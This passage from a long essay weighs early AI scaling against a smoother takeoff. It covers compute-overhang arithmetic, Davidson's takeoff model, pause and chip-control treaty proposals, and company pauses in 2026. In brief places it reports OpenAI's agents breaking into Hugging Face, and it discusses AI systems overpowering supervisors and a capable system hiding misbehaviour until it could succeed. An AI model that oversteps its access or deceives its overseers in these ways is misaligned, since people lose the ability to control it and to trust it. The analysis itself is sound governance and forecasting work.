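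These proposals need an agreement between rivals, and anyone who thinks one is impossible still has to choose between an early takeoff and a fast one. But if companies bring the takeoff forward by scaling early, the two governments also have less time to negotiate. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in August 2026, Kokotajlo put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. That would leave the governments a little over two years to reach a deal before the takeoff starts.

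## How much time does early scaling cost, and how much smoothing does it buy?

So far, most figures for how many months early scaling removes before the takeoff and adds during it have been invented, though a few people have tried to estimate them. The months added are harder to estimate than the months removed, because they depend on how the takeoff would work.

### The break-even point

Early scaling is worthwhile when v × L > E, where E is the early time lost, L is the late time gained, and v is the number of early months that one late month is worth. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post roughly estimated E and L by considering a six-month pause in work on new models. Algorithms would stop improving during the pause, but chips would keep improving. If the two matter about equally, developers would make up half of the lost progress as soon as they resumed work. The pause would therefore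 add six months with today's AI and remove three months with more capable AI. Continuing to scale does the reverse, losing six early months and gaining three late ones, so it is worthwhile only if v is more than 2.

Now suppose that a late month is worth four early ones. The three late months are worth twelve early ones, twice their price. But the smoothing may not happen. If q is the probability that it does, and the early months are lost either way, the trade pays when

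q × v × L > E.

With these figures, q must exceed 6/12, or one half. The table gives the lowest probability of smoothing that would justify losing six early months.

| Value of one late month | Gain of 1 late month | Gain of 3 late months | Gain of 6 late months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 early months | never | never | 50 percent |
| 4 early months | never | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 early months | 60 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |

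Another commenter on the same post thought that time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, and the bottom row shows that ratio.

The three-month figure is based on a guess that hardware and algorithms matter equally. At the growth rates quoted earlier (threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware), hardware supplies only about a fifth of the combined progress. A six-month pause would then mean losing about 1.3 late months, and v would have to be nearly 5. But researchers would keep having ideas during a pause and testing them on small models, so the field would catch up by more than 1.3 months.

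### What a single event costs

In early 2023 Christiano argued with Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, about how much ChatGPT had shortened timelines. Habryka tried to justify the $10 billion guess mentioned earlier. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Perhaps half of that varied from year to year, and perhaps half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. His $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that amount, a share he thought the most successful AI product so far could account for.

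Christiano had objected that people who reason this way attribute large effects to so many events that the sum far exceeds the total. Once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted the $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He thought an increase of that size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than one week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

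Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had shortened timelines by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money it attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, so each dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. He also considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the companies that had been leading.

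A third participant thought the investment totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined in 2023. If that is right, $10 billion is a 20 percent increase, which is eight to ten weeks at Christiano's conversion rate. So some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI investment.

In a different discussion, someone argued that releasing ChatGPT a few months early must have brought transformative AI forward by at least as many months, since investment, demand for chips and the supply of talent all build on themselves. Someone else replied that existing AI companies had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. If ChatGPT had come out later, politicians would also have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down.

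Christiano also made a "wild" guess about the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on human feedback and early language models. He thought it had put him among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over three years, that comes to about three days, and he guessed that he had shortened timelines by "a few days". He didn't think even a week would have done major harm, because so little work on reducing the risk was going on in 2018.

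Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. By his figures, the method as a whole would account for four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that simpler training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka offered Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as a counterexample. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had built it without human feedback, but others in the discussion suspected that Microsoft had merely trained it badly.

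Years of faster spending shorten timelines far more than one product does. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy compared its forecast with *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by only 3 percent a year after it reached about $200 billion. Davidson expected much faster growth, and that difference alone moved his forecast for AI that can do all cognitive work about two years earlier.

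| What moved the date | Early time lost | Late time needed in return, if v is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, by his own guess | a few days | about a day |
| ChatGPT, according to Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | 2 to 7 days |
| ChatGPT, according to Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Faster growth in training spending, according to Davidson | about 2 years | about 6 months |

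(The last row treats all two years as time lost before the takeoff. Davidson's figure is for the date when the takeoff ends, so the true loss before it begins could be larger or smaller.)

### Davidson's takeoff model

Estimating L requires a model of the takeoff. Davidson's uses a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that the takeoff requires. His best guess, four orders of magnitude (10,000-fold), lies between estimates from two comparisons. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would cover the distance, or about five orders of magnitude. In humans, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating from that, "heroically" as he put it, he got about two orders of magnitude.

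Davidson first estimated the speed by assuming that people do all the research. Effective compute then grows at the rates given earlier, fivefold a year and later 2.5-fold, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. His Full Takeoff Model, a computer simulation that includes more of the delays, gives about twelve years.

He then let AI do part of the research. If AI does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI also does far more of its own half than people would have, which helps until the remaining human tasks hold everything up. With Davidson's guess at how tightly they do so, AI that performs a share x of the tasks multiplies the rate of work by somewhere between

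1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³.

Research goes 1.25 to 2 times as fast with 20 percent of tasks automated, 2 to 8 times as fast with half automated, and 4 to 64 times as fast with three quarters automated. This acceleration shortens the takeoff from twelve years to about five. Davidson also ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff lasted just under three years. One in ten lasted less than about ten months, and one in ten lasted more than twelve and a half years.

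Davidson's median simulation reached full automation in 2043. Assuming that AGI needs much less computing power to train moved the median up to late 2033 and shortened the takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

He found the opposite pattern when he kept the difficulty of AGI fixed and changed only the distance. If weaker AI becomes useful sooner, it starts helping with research sooner, so the takeoff is longer and AGI arrives earlier. In his model, a takeoff that lasts two years longer goes with AGI three years sooner, so it must begin five years sooner. Giving up five years before takeoff for two more years of takeoff is a good trade if a year during takeoff is worth more than 2.5 years before it. But companies can't choose to make this trade, because the distance is a fact about the technology.

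Companies do choose how fast to raise spending, but this seems to matter less to the length of the takeoff. Davidson listed the seven inputs that affect it most. The computing needed to train AGI came first and the distance second. Most of the others concern how well research responds to extra researchers and how much the tasks that AI can't yet do slow research down. The growth of spending is not on the list, although it does affect the result.

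Davidson guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI in about 2034. In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander called that far too conservative, though he saw waking up as a gradual process that had only begun. Waking up early has much the same effect as early scaling, because developers use up more of the room to raise spending before the takeoff. When Alexander changed the inputs in the online version of the model, the arrival date moved easily, but most settings still ended in a burst of extremely fast progress. Severe bottlenecks could remove the burst, as could a heavy penalty for splitting research among many workers. If these results are right, early scaling might lengthen the approach to the burst without preventing it.

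### When early spending makes the takeoff faster

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post from late 2023, tested its author's idea that heavier early spending might soften the takeoff. In the model, heavier early spending made the takeoff sharper.

The author imagined that AI developers draw on three reserves, or overhangs, one for each of Davidson's factors of spending, hardware and software. Capability is the total they have drawn so far, measured in orders of magnitude. The takeoff begins when this total reaches a fixed threshold, equivalent to a training run of 10³⁶ calculations, and ends when all three reserves are empty.

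Because the threshold is fixed, developers can't begin the takeoff with every reserve low. If they spend more, they reach the threshold with worse chips and algorithms, and so with more room to improve both. Suppose the takeoff begins once developers have gained ten orders of magnitude. In one world, three came from spending, three from chips and four from software. In another, five came from spending, so developers needed only two from chips and three from software. The takeoff starts earlier in the second world, with two orders of magnitude less spending in reserve but one more in each of chips and software.

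The speed at the start of the takeoff, which is also its peak, is then

speed = spending left × r₁ + chip improvement left × r₂ + software improvement left × r₃ × (training spending)^¼ / 33.

Each r is a constant divided by the time it takes to put that kind of improvement into use. Before allowing for those delays, the constant makes developers use up their reserves about a hundred times faster than before the takeoff. The fourth root reflects the number of AI researchers a developer can run. A training budget a hundred times larger pays for a supercomputer that can run about ten times as many copies of the larger model after training it. The author assumed that a hundred times as many copies do only ten times as much research, because identical copies duplicate each other's work. So a 10,000-fold increase in spending makes software improve ten times as fast.

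The author then supposed that developers use up their reserve of spending three times as fast before the takeoff. Peak speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year if the effect of extra copies is left out, and from 24 to 52 if it is included. At 24 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute grows tenfold about every two weeks, and at 52 it does so about every week.

The author warned that these figures are much more illustrative than predictive, and that only the relative change deserves attention. Some of the constants are arbitrary, and others were chosen so that the takeoff would begin close to 2040. The author spent 33 hours on the post and said it might be wrong in important ways. As a check, the author increased spending growth in Davidson's model, which also tended to make the peak faster, but didn't think this was enough to show that the simpler model was right.

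Even if its assumptions hold, the result depends on the timeline. If AGI is far off, spending will reach its limit before the takeoff, so early scaling leaves the takeoff's peak speed unchanged and gives people longer to study more capable models. Heavier spending raises the peak speed only if the timeline is short and developers would otherwise have reached the threshold before hitting that limit.

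The backfire model also starts the takeoff much later than Davidson's report does, at AI that can do about 90 percent of cognitive tasks rather than 20 percent. Extra months between those points count as takeoff only under Davidson's definition, so early scaling could lengthen the takeoff as he defines it and still make the last part steeper.

Whether early scaling smooths the takeoff depends on which reserve developers can use up fastest once the takeoff starts. Christiano's argument makes most sense if that reserve is money, and the backfire argument makes most sense if it is software. Davidson's simulations suggest that the answer changes during the takeoff. The table shows his median doubling times.

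| Time until AI can do all cognitive tasks | Software doubles in | Computing per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

A developer that triples its share of the world's chips every year doubles it in about 0.6 years. Software improves much more slowly than that five years before the end, and much faster in the final year. On these figures, using up the spending reserve beforehand removes a surge from the early and middle part of the takeoff, but leaves more software improvement for the last year, when AI can find it fastest. By Christiano's reasoning, those last months are also the most valuable.

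### Objections to the backfire model

One reader replied that the model understates the benefits of raising spending quickly. The author had treated the spending reserve as constant, but the reader said it depends on how many chips the world makes and expected it to double every couple of years as production grows. Starting the takeoff sooner would leave the reserve less time to grow. The author found the point interesting and said they would see whether the model was easy to correct.

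The correction favours early scaling, but it may be small. If the reserve doubles every two years, a takeoff that begins 20 months sooner starts with a reserve about 1.8 times smaller. That is a quarter of an order of magnitude, compared with four orders of magnitude for the whole reserve in the model. The correction would matter more over a ten-year delay, in which the reserve would grow 32-fold.

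The effect of extra copies is less certain, and it accounts for nearly all of the increase in peak speed. The author acknowledged that this effect could be greatly overestimated, because developers will find ways to get better results by running a model for longer on each task, as they already do with models trained to reason step by step. If the first AI researchers each need a great deal of computing power, developers can run fewer of them.

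The author suggested that if developers would otherwise get their first 10,000 AI researchers in 2030, it could be safer to have ten in 2029 and use a thousand times as much computing for each. This would also trade a shorter timeline for a smoother takeoff, but developers would do it by using more computing to run existing models instead of training much larger ones. For similar reasons, the author thought that work on better software could be beneficial, and that a large open-source community might slow the takeoff by finding improvements before it begins.

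Another reader objected that technical limits determine the speed of a takeoff only if nobody is controlling it, so coordination could slow it however much is left in the reserves.

The possibility of a backfire raises the odds that an advocate of early scaling needs. In the example at the start of this section, early scaling cost six early months and had some chance of adding three late ones, and each late month was worth four early ones. Suppose that when it fails to lengthen the takeoff it shortens it by three months. The trade then pays only if

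4 × (3q − 3(1 − q)) > 6,

so q has to exceed three quarters instead of one half.

### Newer models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts timelines and takeoff together, giving dates for an "automated coder" (AI that fully automates programming) and for superintelligence. The December 2025 version puts the automated coder about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI before that point.

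One person who experimented with the model found that the later the automated coder arrives, the longer superintelligence takes to follow. They changed one input, which sets how much easier or harder it gets to double the length of the programming tasks AI can complete. At 0.90, where each doubling is easier than the last, the gap is 2.7 years, and at 1.00 it is more than four. At 0.99, the automated coder arrives in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Someone else guessed that the gap is longer simply because it begins later, when computing power is growing more slowly.

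If that guess is right, later takeoffs are slower in this model, which looks like the reverse of Altman's claim. But the delay comes from harder technology, and companies keep raising their spending in the meantime. By 2040 they have used up much of the rapid growth in computing that would have sped up a takeoff in the early 2030s. This supports Christiano's view that a takeoff is slower after spending has stopped surging. It doesn't show that anyone should hurry, because in this model waiting is enough to end the surge. A test of early scaling would have to raise spending in the years before the automated coder, keep the technology equally hard, and measure how much each stage shortens or lengthens.

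*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses fewer assumptions and forecasts only the arrival date. It treats programming and research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run) as a single ability. The AI Futures Project's model adds a second phase in which AI with superhuman taste speeds up research further. If such taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient, the takeoff could be faster than the METR model implies. That extra speed would come from the software reserve, which spending more on chips does little to reduce.

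## Could a compute overhang be kept from causing a jump?

Scaling early is one way to use up a compute overhang before takeoff begins. But an overhang causes no jump while it stays unused. If governments or companies could control how fast developers use it, they could slow AI down, keep the years that early scaling would give up, and still have a gradual takeoff. The case for scaling early depends on whether they could keep that control over a large overhang.

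### The case that a pause would backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a compute overhang would cause a jump. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to fast takeoffs, and expects a gradual takeoff by default because each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in compute. A pause would make takeoff less gradual. Most proposals at the time restricted AI software but not hardware, since graphics chips have so many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

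Belrose also expected politics to end the pause suddenly. Countries outside it would keep advancing, and as they caught up, governments inside it would come under pressure to lift it quickly. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. A global pause would leave no outside countries to catch up, but Belrose opposed that too, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely.

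These figures leave out software. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, ten years of progress would multiply the 16-fold gain from hardware by about 59,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, also assumes this rate. One forum commenter thought that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place.

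*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions a worst case in which a pause holds until dangerous models run on consumer-grade hardware, and then nobody can govern them. A rough calculation shows how soon this might happen. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together, would need almost a thousand years for such a run at half their theoretical speed. If the number of calculations needed fell threefold a year, the chips could do it in one year after a little over six years of progress. One home computer, with a third to a tenth of the power of a single H100, would reach that point about four years later. These dates are probably too early, because neither setup has enough memory to train a model of that size with current methods.

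### Would the jump be as large as Belrose fears?

One reply to Belrose's essay accepted that a pause creates some overhang, but argued that a rapid rise in training compute would be less likely, smaller and less harmful than the essay suggests.

The writer expected a smaller jump because the price of compute didn't seem to be what limited training runs. In 2023 developers had only recently spent more than $10 million on one, although they could have paid for far more. Perhaps returns fall sharply when a run is more than a couple of orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, or very large chip clusters are too hard to coordinate. AI also speeds up AI research, so the takeoff would be fairly fast even without a pause, and a pause would speed it up less than it seems.

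The writer thought a rapid rise was less likely because some pauses needn't end before AGI arrives. If a cap stopped training runs just short of AGI, developers might still reach it under the cap through better algorithms and by using more compute to run existing models. The writer also thought an overhang was less harmful because they gave more weight than Belrose did to total time, relative to time with powerful models. They were more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful that present research would help, so they would accept a small overhang to gain a moderate amount of time.

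The argument about price has weakened since then, because developers have raised spending on the largest runs roughly fiftyfold, to about $500 million, though over several years. A pause that lasts until AGI would prevent a surge in training compute, but algorithms could still improve, and in Davidson's simulations software improves fastest in the last year before full automation.

To judge the size of the jump, AI Impacts suggests imagining that someone had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the result would have been much weaker than GPT-4, then much of the progress came from what researchers learned in between, and a developer leaving a pause couldn't return to the old trend just by buying more compute.

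A search for overhangs in other technologies found few, which is somewhat reassuring. Land speed records showed a partial one that didn't last, and the United States navy may have had something similar between the world wars. But a commenter on the AI Impacts blog pointed out that the bottleneck for most technologies is research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

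### What a sudden scale-up would need

The supply of chips and powered data centres limits how fast a developer can scale up training. A run a hundred times larger than the biggest of 2025, finished in three months, would need about 6.4 million H100s, which would cost $200 billion at 2025 prices. At one kilowatt per chip, a low figure once cooling is included, they would draw more than six gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but the developer would still have to build the data centres and connect them to the grid, which takes years. It would also need a great deal of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty lists as another supply-chain bottleneck. By the estimates given earlier, the next generation of training runs will cost only 2 to 20 times as much as the present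 one, so a hundredfold rise would go well beyond that.

These physical limits prevent a jump only if developers still have to build the capacity when a pause ends, so they are strongest after a pause that also stops construction. If the rules stop large training runs but still let people use AI, companies will keep building data centres for their customers and can switch them to training within weeks of the rules lapsing.

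Some people think that a pause would lead to fewer chips than there would otherwise be, even without a rule limiting them, because manufacturers expand when they expect AI companies to buy more. Demand for AI has already led companies to expand chip production and restart nuclear plants. On this view, faster AI development increases the compute available as well as using up the existing surplus. A pause would reduce the chip supply by less if existing models kept earning enough to pay for new data centres.

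### Capping the rate of growth

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), suggested that the leading developers could agree, backed by a new international organisation, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Such a cap does not have to end all at once. In the earlier example, a six-year freeze left developers able to scale up 800-fold. If a cap then let training compute grow fourfold a year, they would take almost five years to scale up that much.

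It is hard to choose what to cap. There is no agreed measure of capability, and tests may miss what a system can do. Inspectors can count training compute, but that count leaves out better algorithms. If a cap lets training compute double each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute still grows sixfold. A cap that is too tight also lets the overhang grow. Hardware alone improves about 1.35-fold a year, so the overhang keeps growing under any cap that allows less growth than that.

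*Governance of superintelligence* also warned that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work. Its reasons were that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that more and more developers are trying to build it. Both trends would also weaken a growth cap, since a developer outside the agreement can ignore the limit and needs less money to do so each year.

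*AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes basing the limit on how long a skilled team would need to get from what the rules permit to dangerous AI. As chips and algorithms improved, regulators would have to tighten the limit to keep this breakout time from shrinking.

### Resuming in stages

Governments could also end a pause gradually. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but called that scenario a straw man. Belrose had already argued that even with a phase-out, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster than without a pause.

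That is true, but the size of the effect depends on how long the phase-out lasts. The table uses Belrose's ten-year pause and 16-fold improvement, and assumes hardware keeps improving at the same rate afterwards.

| How the pause ends | Growth in compute per dollar that developers may use |
|---|---|
| All at once | 16-fold immediately |
| Over 2 years | 5.3-fold a year |
| Over 5 years | 2.3-fold a year |
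| Over 10 years | 1.7-fold a year |
| No pause, for comparison | 1.3-fold a year |

Lifting a ten-year pause in stages would work well for hardware but badly for algorithms if nobody had restrained research on them during the pause. With a five-year phase-out, hardware would add roughly as much growth each year as rising spending has in recent years, and with a ten-year phase-out it would add less. But if researchers had improved algorithms threefold a year during the pause, effective compute per dollar would grow about 16-fold a year even with a ten-year phase-out.

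It also requires the agreement to last until the final stage. In *New report*, the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's treaty, one participant preferred a smooth takeoff to pausing for thirty years and then going very quickly. Another agreed, but said that anyone able to choose a smooth takeoff now could choose one later. The first replied that such a regime had often broken down in several wargames their group had run, though some measures would make it harder for countries to leave. If they are right, an overhang is dangerous largely because the agreement could collapse, leaving nobody following a schedule.

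### Limiting chips

MIRI's treaty would limit the chips themselves. An international technical body would monitor AI chip factories or have them shut down, and would track every sale. Signatories would also restrict research on more efficient chips and on ways of making them. The narrow supply chain makes this more feasible than it sounds. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) likewise proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to compute.

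Someone who works on the AI Futures Project's model has calculated what a freeze on compute might do. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI fully automates programming in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.3 years later. If the compute used for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, full automation comes in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, full automation comes only about a year later than it would have without the freeze, in March 2031, but the takeoff lasts four years.

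In both cases the takeoff starts later and lasts longer, a combination that advocates of early scaling say is hard to get. This happens because growing compute for experiments accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. The calculation leaves out AI that improves hardware and assumes that the freeze never ends, so it can't show what would happen if the freeze were lifted. Another participant suspected that enough chips already exist to produce AI far beyond human ability, and guessed that ending all chip production would lengthen timelines by a factor of only 1.3 to 3.

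The existing stock is also the hardest part to control. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. They also doubt that countries would believe each other's voluntary declarations. Under their proposed treaty, intelligence agencies and police would search for chips using purchase records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone holding more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place would have to move them to a monitored facility. The technical body could limit how fast the chips there exchange data, which would make it hard to turn chips that serve customers into one large training cluster.

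### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would rather not restrict research, but argue that chip controls fail without such restrictions. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks to a third of its size each year, until they have to watch ordinary computers. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of progress in one step. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute from the start.

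The treaty would ban research on methods that would greatly increase general capability or greatly reduce the compute needed to reach it. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence that someone had done secret research.

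A few thousand people are still much harder to monitor than a few factories, because they can do research without a large building. When someone in the discussion of *New report* asked how the authorities would decide what counts as forbidden research, one of the treaty's drafters replied that they did not yet have good answers on the details. Another reader objected that a ban would badly slow alignment research, and that it would be better to study the most capable models that people can control safely. A third thought the international body could grant more compute to safety researchers who showed that they needed it.

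Controlling chips may also slow research. One person in the exchange about a compute freeze guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, because researchers need ever larger experiments. If so, a freeze would halve the speed of algorithmic progress as well as stop training runs from growing.

### What the treaties do with the overhang

The treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The largest runs of 2025 were about 500 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, so the treaty leaves a very large overhang in place and relies on preventing that compute from being used for prohibited training runs.

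How long that lock lasts depends on which countries sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, though algorithmic progress outside the agreement could erode it over many years.

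A member could also break the agreement openly. If it still had its chips, it might build superintelligence before the others could stop it, whereas if everyone had destroyed the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI's drafters chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using present AI, and relied on inspections and enforcement to limit the added risk. A country must give twelve months' notice before leaving, and in that time the other members can make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks or military force against facilities developing it.

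Other drafts place less weight on the overhang. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous training, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a threshold above which developers face audits, and safety institutes that could pause a project. A threshold like this controls each large run but doesn't stop chips and algorithms from accumulating. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would put most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organisation and adjust the permitted capability over time. This amounts to a growth cap with physical control of the chips.

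MIRI's drafters list possible conditions for a controlled exit, such as an alignment field with years of successes, strong protection against misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. One critic in the discussion of the treaty said this wasn't much of an exit plan, because the treaty also slows the safety research that would meet the conditions.

### How much enforcement each overhang needs

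Money and new chips are the easiest reserves to control. A handful of companies make almost all of the chips, and a developer can't hide a run that needs tens of thousands of them from a government that knows where they are. An agreement between the United States and China, with the cooperation of the countries that host the chip industry, could probably keep that part of an overhang from causing a jump for as long as both kept to it. Chips already in data centres need closer control, with inspectors on site and limits on the connections between chips. Small hidden clusters matter little at first, but they matter more each year as algorithms improve.

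The table extends the earlier calculation for a hidden cluster of 16 H100s. It shows how many years would pass before the cluster could repeat one of the largest runs of 2025 in a single year.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Years until the cluster could do it |
|---|---|
| Present speed (3-fold a year) | 6 |
| Half speed, if a freeze on compute slows research | 13 |
| Quarter speed, if a research ban halves it again | 25 |

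Controlling chips is probably enough for a slowdown of a few years, since two years of algorithmic progress at the present speed would make hidden clusters only nine times more effective. A two-decade halt also needs the research ban, and governments have never had to police a ban on ideas that people can test on equipment they might have at home. Scher and colleagues wrote that their proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it and the political will doesn't yet exist.

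This control would require a good deal of surveillance, which is why Belrose objects even to a pause that works. MIRI's drafters answer that superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, which they consider a greater threat to freedom than inspectors in data centres. People who find both prospects unacceptable have a reason to prefer early scaling, but it would use up only the overhang in money and chips, and better algorithms could still be discovered later.

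## Can time given up early be bought back by slowing down later?

Governments that controlled chips could probably keep an overhang from causing a jump in capabilities for a few years. But nobody can recover a lost year of preparation. Once a company has built a more capable model, the time to prepare before it existed is gone, and its rivals know what is possible. Some people therefore argue that anyone unsure about the trade should keep the year.

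Their reasoning is that a company can revise one choice and not the other. If it holds back this year, it can still scale up next year, but if it scales up this year, it can't undo that. Let m be the chance that governments and companies could manage the overhang if nobody scaled early. In those cases people would get a gradual takeoff anyway, so the late months that early scaling adds matter only in the rest. With E, L and v as in the break-even formula above, the trade pays when

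(1 − m) × v × L > E.

In the earlier example, where six early months buy three late ones worth four each, the trade stops paying once m reaches one half.

The downside of holding back grows with time. At recent rates of progress, a fixed training budget would do about four times as much after one year and about a million times as much after ten. The downside of keeping the choice open for a year is fairly small, but keeping it open for a decade depends on people being able to manage the overhang. A company that waits until powerful AI is close also can't scale gradually by spreading its spending over earlier years, so holding back for too long is also irreversible.

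### Waiting until the warnings are clear

Defenders of early scaling answer, as Altman did in 2023, that people can slow down later, when they know what they are dealing with. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also thinks it is better to slow down late. A pause made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the time. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cheating. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, while he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

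Suppose early scaling shortened the time before the takeoff by 20 months, as in the example of the $10 billion and $1 billion runs, and ignore any smoothing it produced. A pause of D months close to the dangerous point is worth v × D early months if it happens. The table shows how likely the pause must be to make up for the 20 months.

| Length of the late pause | A late month is worth 2 early ones | 4 early ones | 10 early ones |
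|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | never enough | never enough | 67 percent |
| 6 months | never enough | 83 percent | 33 percent |
| 12 months | 83 percent | 42 percent | 17 percent |
| 24 months | 42 percent | 21 percent | 8 percent |

For work that nobody can speed up, only a certain pause of 20 months would do.

These odds make the plan look better than it is, because people might also pause in a world that scaled later. The pause is a benefit of early scaling only if early scaling makes it longer or more likely. Early scaling might do so by leaving more months between the first clear warning and the dangerous systems. But it might also make the pause shorter or less likely, since by then more companies would have more money at stake.

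In his December 2022 exchange with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, Christiano guessed that concern would produce a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but somewhat subtle, and one to two years in a typical case where the outlook was bad. He thought institutions and politics would make longer delays hard. Alfour agreed with the estimates and attributed much of the delay to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind being both worried and ahead.

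Christiano expected companies to act on evidence much more frightening than anything available in 2022, such as a test in which AI systems had a real chance of overpowering their supervisors. Alfour doubted that people would get such warnings, because laboratory demonstrations wouldn't persuade anyone and a capable system wouldn't misbehave in the real world until it could succeed. Christiano acknowledged that people might see the problem clearly but be unable to fix it or say how large the risk was, and that the world would then move on after a short delay.

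### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Making up for time given up early by slowing down later depends on promises like the old one, and Anthropic withdrew that promise because keeping it could have meant falling behind.

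Companies nevertheless slowed down several times that year without such a pledge. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside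 cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

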